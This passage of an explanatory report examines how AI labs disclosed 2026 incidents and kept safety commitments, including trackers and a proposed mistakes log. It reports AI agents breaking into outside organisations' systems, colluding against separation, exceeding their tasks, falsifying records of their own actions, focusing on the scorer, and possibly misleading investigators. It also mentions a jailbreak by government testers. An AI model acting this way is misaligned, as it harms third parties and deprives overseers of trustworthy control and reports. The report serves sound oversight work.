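One of OpenAI's remedies requires staff to pause the activity when the most serious kind of alert goes off, unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule is precise enough to check, and Google's engineers would approve of the wording, but only people inside OpenAI can see whether staff follow it.

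Anthropic's July post discloses more about the instructions, including that the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as orders, such as telling a model not to use the internet, because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

In the 31 August follow-up, Anthropic also disclosed problems that no victim or reporter had forced it to admit. It had discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained Claude on its own written reasoning, which labs try to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It also admitted that human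 reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These admissions are the most trustworthy part of the post, but they come after a long account of other things.

Meta disclosed far less at first. In a statement on 5 August, it attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which Anthropic had also used, and said that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, much as other companies' models had. Meta did not name the model. The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, released the month before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

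Meta had promised a full retrospective. By 16 September, Ball (2026) had complained in a headline in *This Week In AI Docs*, a newsletter on AI documentation, that Meta had written fifteen words about the website its model breached. Meta could have said more without identifying the victim, as Anthropic did when it described the effects on each of three unnamed organisations.

### What outside reviewers could examine

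OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate its models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The groups had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were.

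Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many took part despite recognising that it was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although the investigators saw this only in small, obvious experiments. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans and were instead concerned with the scorer.

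The investigators disclose how they worked. They spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them a fuller set, about 1,300 in all. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

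OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts in the public one. It also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admit that, while drafting and negotiating, they kept in mind that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. That is a good reason not to let companies decide whether they are investigated.

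METR wants more than this. According to The Decoder, it has called for independent investigations into root causes and thinks a thorough one should establish which safeguards were active. Still, OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the incident. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was discussing a similar review with METR, and as of 31 August it was still planning one.

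### Whether the public knows only what labs choose to tell

The main criticism of these disclosures is that they are voluntary, so the public knows only what companies choose to tell. The summer's events partly support this criticism. Hugging Face raised the subject publicly before OpenAI knew it was involved, and The Information reported Meta's incident before Meta did. Only Anthropic disclosed incidents that no outsider is known to have found, and it looked for them only after OpenAI's embarrassment.

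Three cases, only one of them disclosed voluntarily, are too few to predict what a lab will do next time. The sample is also biased, because it leaves out any incident that the victim misses and the lab keeps quiet about. Such incidents could exist, since Anthropic's two victims had noticed nothing. A lab has less reason to disclose an incident when the victims haven't noticed it, even though it has plenty of time to do so before they find out.

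Labs clearly know about more misbehaviour than they disclose in individual announcements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documents 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for the report. It is a real gain in openness, though it too depended on the companies' cooperation.

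The companies deserve credit for the disclosures they did make, because these brought legal and political scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of its technical report, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Two days after Meta's statement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg questioning Meta's safeguards and its reasons for weakening them during tests. These are reasonable responses to a break-in, but they also give other labs a reason to keep quiet. But OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search, through which two organisations learned that an intruder had been in their systems. This is the best evidence from the summer that publication helps people outside the company.

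California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make it work), counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

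A break-in that injured nobody would probably have to fit that last category, and a company's lawyers could argue that it didn't. Reports that the law requires go to the state in confidence. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027. California officials may therefore learn things that a lab would rather not publish, but if a model breaks into an organisation's systems, the law doesn't give that organisation a right to hear about it from the lab.

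## Outside trackers and calls for a standing record

When Anthropic explained Claude Code's decline in April 2026, it did not revisit the promises it had made the previous September, so users had to compare the two accounts themselves. Several groups outside the labs routinely do this kind of checking and publish trackers, which record what AI companies have promised and whether they did it. The groups' methods differ so much that the same lab can look good on one tracker and bad on another.

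### How the trackers work

Some trackers are just lists. Zach Stein-Perlman's one-person project, AI Lab Watch, has a page listing the labs' commitments and another listing "integrity incidents", such as broken promises and misleading statements. Stein-Perlman chooses the entries and asks readers to suggest more. When a reader of *New page*, the post announcing the incidents page, remarked on how short Google DeepMind's section was, Stein-Perlman gave the company a little credit for it. But Stein-Perlman had dropped a plan to compare the labs overall, lacking confidence in any such judgment.

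*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, puts "What They Say" beside "What They Do." One entry contrasts Sam Altman's warning that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later prediction that human-level AI will change the world less than people think. Altman may have changed his forecast opportunistically, but he didn't break a promise. The page also seems to be out of date. In September 2025 it still gave Anthropic's valuation as $18.4 billion, and the newest model in its Anthropic entries was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

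At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. These are policies on which dangers they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded each company's policy on its Seoul Tracker and announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The tracker's author sensibly advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, but whether a company published anything is a matter of fact. By December 2025 twenty companies had signed and twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight signatories had nothing that METR counted.

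The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, where it records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group was still reporting new findings in 2026, which Gallagher sets out on its behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The clearest finding concerns xAI, which in August 2025 published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

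Watchtower's entry on Google relies more on inference. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. She may be right, but Google could have tested the update privately.

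The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, released the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at set danger thresholds. This finding is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing old and new policies. The grades depend on a panel that largely shares the institute's worries, and Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers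 download and adapt their models.

Wang, Huang and colleagues used a stricter method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 conference paper. They split the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for the 16 companies that signed. A company scored a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked about. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 54%. Eleven companies got zero for protecting their model weights. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may protect its weights well and have good reason to say little about how. The paper covers a single period, and nobody is required to update it.

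### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's most serious charge against OpenAI depends on how one reads a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its columns list dangerous abilities, the risks they create and the safeguards OpenAI will require. A model counts as High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the safeguards column requires, among other things, protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The risk column includes the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's own controls, but describes this as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

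On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had treated as High for cybersecurity. It wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this classification activated the associated safeguards. Much later in the document, it noted that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

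The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating California's SB 53. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

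The text supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI mentions autonomy when describing the risk but doesn't make it a condition for the safeguard, though it does limit the safeguard to large-scale internal use. OpenAI also covers long-range autonomy in a separate table, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for models that are High in any category. If that entry already covers models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the line under cybersecurity adds little unless it also applies to models without autonomy.

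The passage is slightly ambiguous, although Zvi Mowshowitz found it unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. In April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded only that High cyber ability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. It had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that rating out, and Mowshowitz argues that it should have applied the same caution to autonomy. The system card also gives some reason to doubt that the model lacked this autonomy, since US government testers saw it still finding new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work.

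OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had not met it. The company deserves credit for publishing the facts its critics used, but it should have settled what its rule meant before it had a model to release, as the Midas Project argued. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

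The argument resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Johnston said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". He also thought they had reached Critical, the level above High, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, though he admitted that the definition was vague enough to dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question and pointed to its continuing review. In August it paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

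### Why open labs collect more entries

OpenAI and Anthropic talk more about safety and make more promises than some rivals. This is good, but it also gives critics more chances to catch them breaking their word, a problem Stein-Perlman raised in *New page*. At the time, Stein-Perlman knew of no integrity incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal affairs, because the company never talked about safety, so the lack of known incidents was no reason to trust it.

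Scorecards based on disclosure have the opposite bias. OpenAI came top in Wang and colleagues' paper partly because it publishes a lot, which also gives critics many apparent breaches to point to. The three companies that received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute all ignored its survey, so it's hard to tell how much their grades reflect bad conduct rather than silence.

The bias matters because it can change what labs do. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke its framework, but regrets that SB 53 would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. OpenAI would have been much harder to accuse if its framework had been vaguer and its system card had not included the note. Strict promises can also distort a lab's judgment of its own models. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell founder, later helped design Anthropic's safety framework. Under that framework,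 a dangerous enough model could force the company to slow down. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Trackers could reduce the bias by counting the promises a lab kept as well as those it broke. A lab that has broken three promises out of forty probably deserves more trust than one that has never made any, but a list of incidents alone makes it look less trustworthy.

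### When a change of mind is a breach

ControlAI lists a promise by Anthropic not to work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, followed by its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as better than competitors' models. People have argued for years about whether Anthropic ever promised this. The written evidence critics cite is thin, mainly a line in a blog post that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities". But Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen left conversations with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees gave outsiders the same impression.

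Anthropic's defenders argue that critics treated a loose intention as a promise, and that labs will stop sharing their thinking if people treat every remark this way. They are right that an intention is not a commitment, and private assurances are too hard to check to count as one. The critics' better argument is that Anthropic didn't correct the belief that it had made a commitment, though it benefited from that belief and must have known how widespread it was. It could have written one paragraph explaining that it had never had such a policy, or that it had changed its mind.

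A similar argument arose in 2024 over the UK's AI institute. Many people, reportedly including some at the institute, believed that leading labs had promised to let it test their models before release, and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their word. The published agreement contained no clear promise of such access. The belief seems to have come largely from an ambiguous statement by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who had some reason to make the deal sound firmer than it was. The labs could have corrected this, though contradicting a prime minister during negotiations would have been awkward. OpenAI has since given the institute early access to several models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the institute's testers needed about ten hours to devise a single-message attack that could bypass the safeguards.

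Anthropic's promise to pause was much firmer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model reached a particular ability before a particular safeguard was in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Gallagher reports that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Announcing the change and giving a reason was better than quietly ignoring the rule, but the promise was never worth much if it could not withstand competition, the most predictable reason to break it.

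Some participants in these arguments suggested a category between a vague intention and a vow, in which a lab follows a policy until it announces a change. This seems workable if the lab announces the change before it has a model the old rule would cover. OpenAI was too late by that test with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it published its interpretation along with the model.

### Proposals for a record kept by the lab

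Trackers can include only the failures that outsiders notice, but a lab could also record those that nobody else can see. Wang and colleagues recommend part of such a record. They want companies to report publicly on what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making it, and to make commitments precise enough that readers know what evidence would show they were kept. But a single report soon goes out of date, and it would leave out mistakes that broke no commitment.

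Aviation has a well-tested way of collecting those mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses and their own errors. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental violation. A similar system for AI would suit events like the unauthorised internet use that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026.

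Anthropic has already published some admissions of this kind. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed what it had found in its first review of its own compliance. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests, and had left out standard techniques that might have slightly improved its models' performance in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. The failings were small, but outsiders would probably never have discovered them, which makes the admission more credible. However, Anthropic put them in an announcement about a new policy, while GiveWell's page is easier to use because it keeps old mistakes and later updates in one place.

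A lab's own record would also need checking. Gallagher supports independent audits, which a new institute called AVERI is preparing for, but warns that an auditor can only test a company against existing standards, and if those are weak, the company will pass. She compares this with accounting, where a separate non-profit, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules for American companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed that governments set the goals for AI safety and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. The policy writer Dean Ball prefers to leave the methods to technologists because the technology changes quickly. A mistakes log could start before anyone settles that argument, since it needs only the promises a lab has already made.

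The GPT-5.3-Codex case shows which fields an entry would need.

| Field | What OpenAI could have written |
|---|---|
| The promise, with its date | 15 April 2025: misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cybersecurity |
| What happened | We released such a model on 5 February 2026, with internal monitoring that would not have met this standard |
| Who noticed, and when | Our own staff, with the date |
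| Cause | The text did not match what we meant |
| Who disagrees | The Midas Project, which thinks the text was clear |
| Remedy, with a deadline | Clearer wording, by a stated date |
| Later updates | Whether we met the deadline, and what we have learned since |

OpenAI had already disclosed much of this in the system card. It did not give the date when it noticed the problem, and it promised clearer wording only in "future versions" of the framework.

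### Objections to a lab's log

Lawyers will object that SB 53 turns an entry like this into evidence of a violation, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The greater danger is that labs will respond by making weaker promises. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for legal requirements in May, although it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. Lawmakers could copy aviation and reduce the penalty for accidental breaches that a company reports before anyone else finds them.

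Security is a good reason to leave some details out of an entry, since describing poorly protected model weights would help thieves, but it seldom justifies leaving out the whole entry. A lab can publish the date and type of failure first and add the details once it has fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues accept that companies have to keep some security practices secret, but think they could probably reveal more than they do without hurting themselves.

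It's harder to answer the objection that the most candid lab would have the longest list of failures. Trackers could help by marking which breaches a lab reported itself and treating those more leniently than breaches that outsiders uncovered. A lab would then benefit from reporting a breach before outsiders found it.
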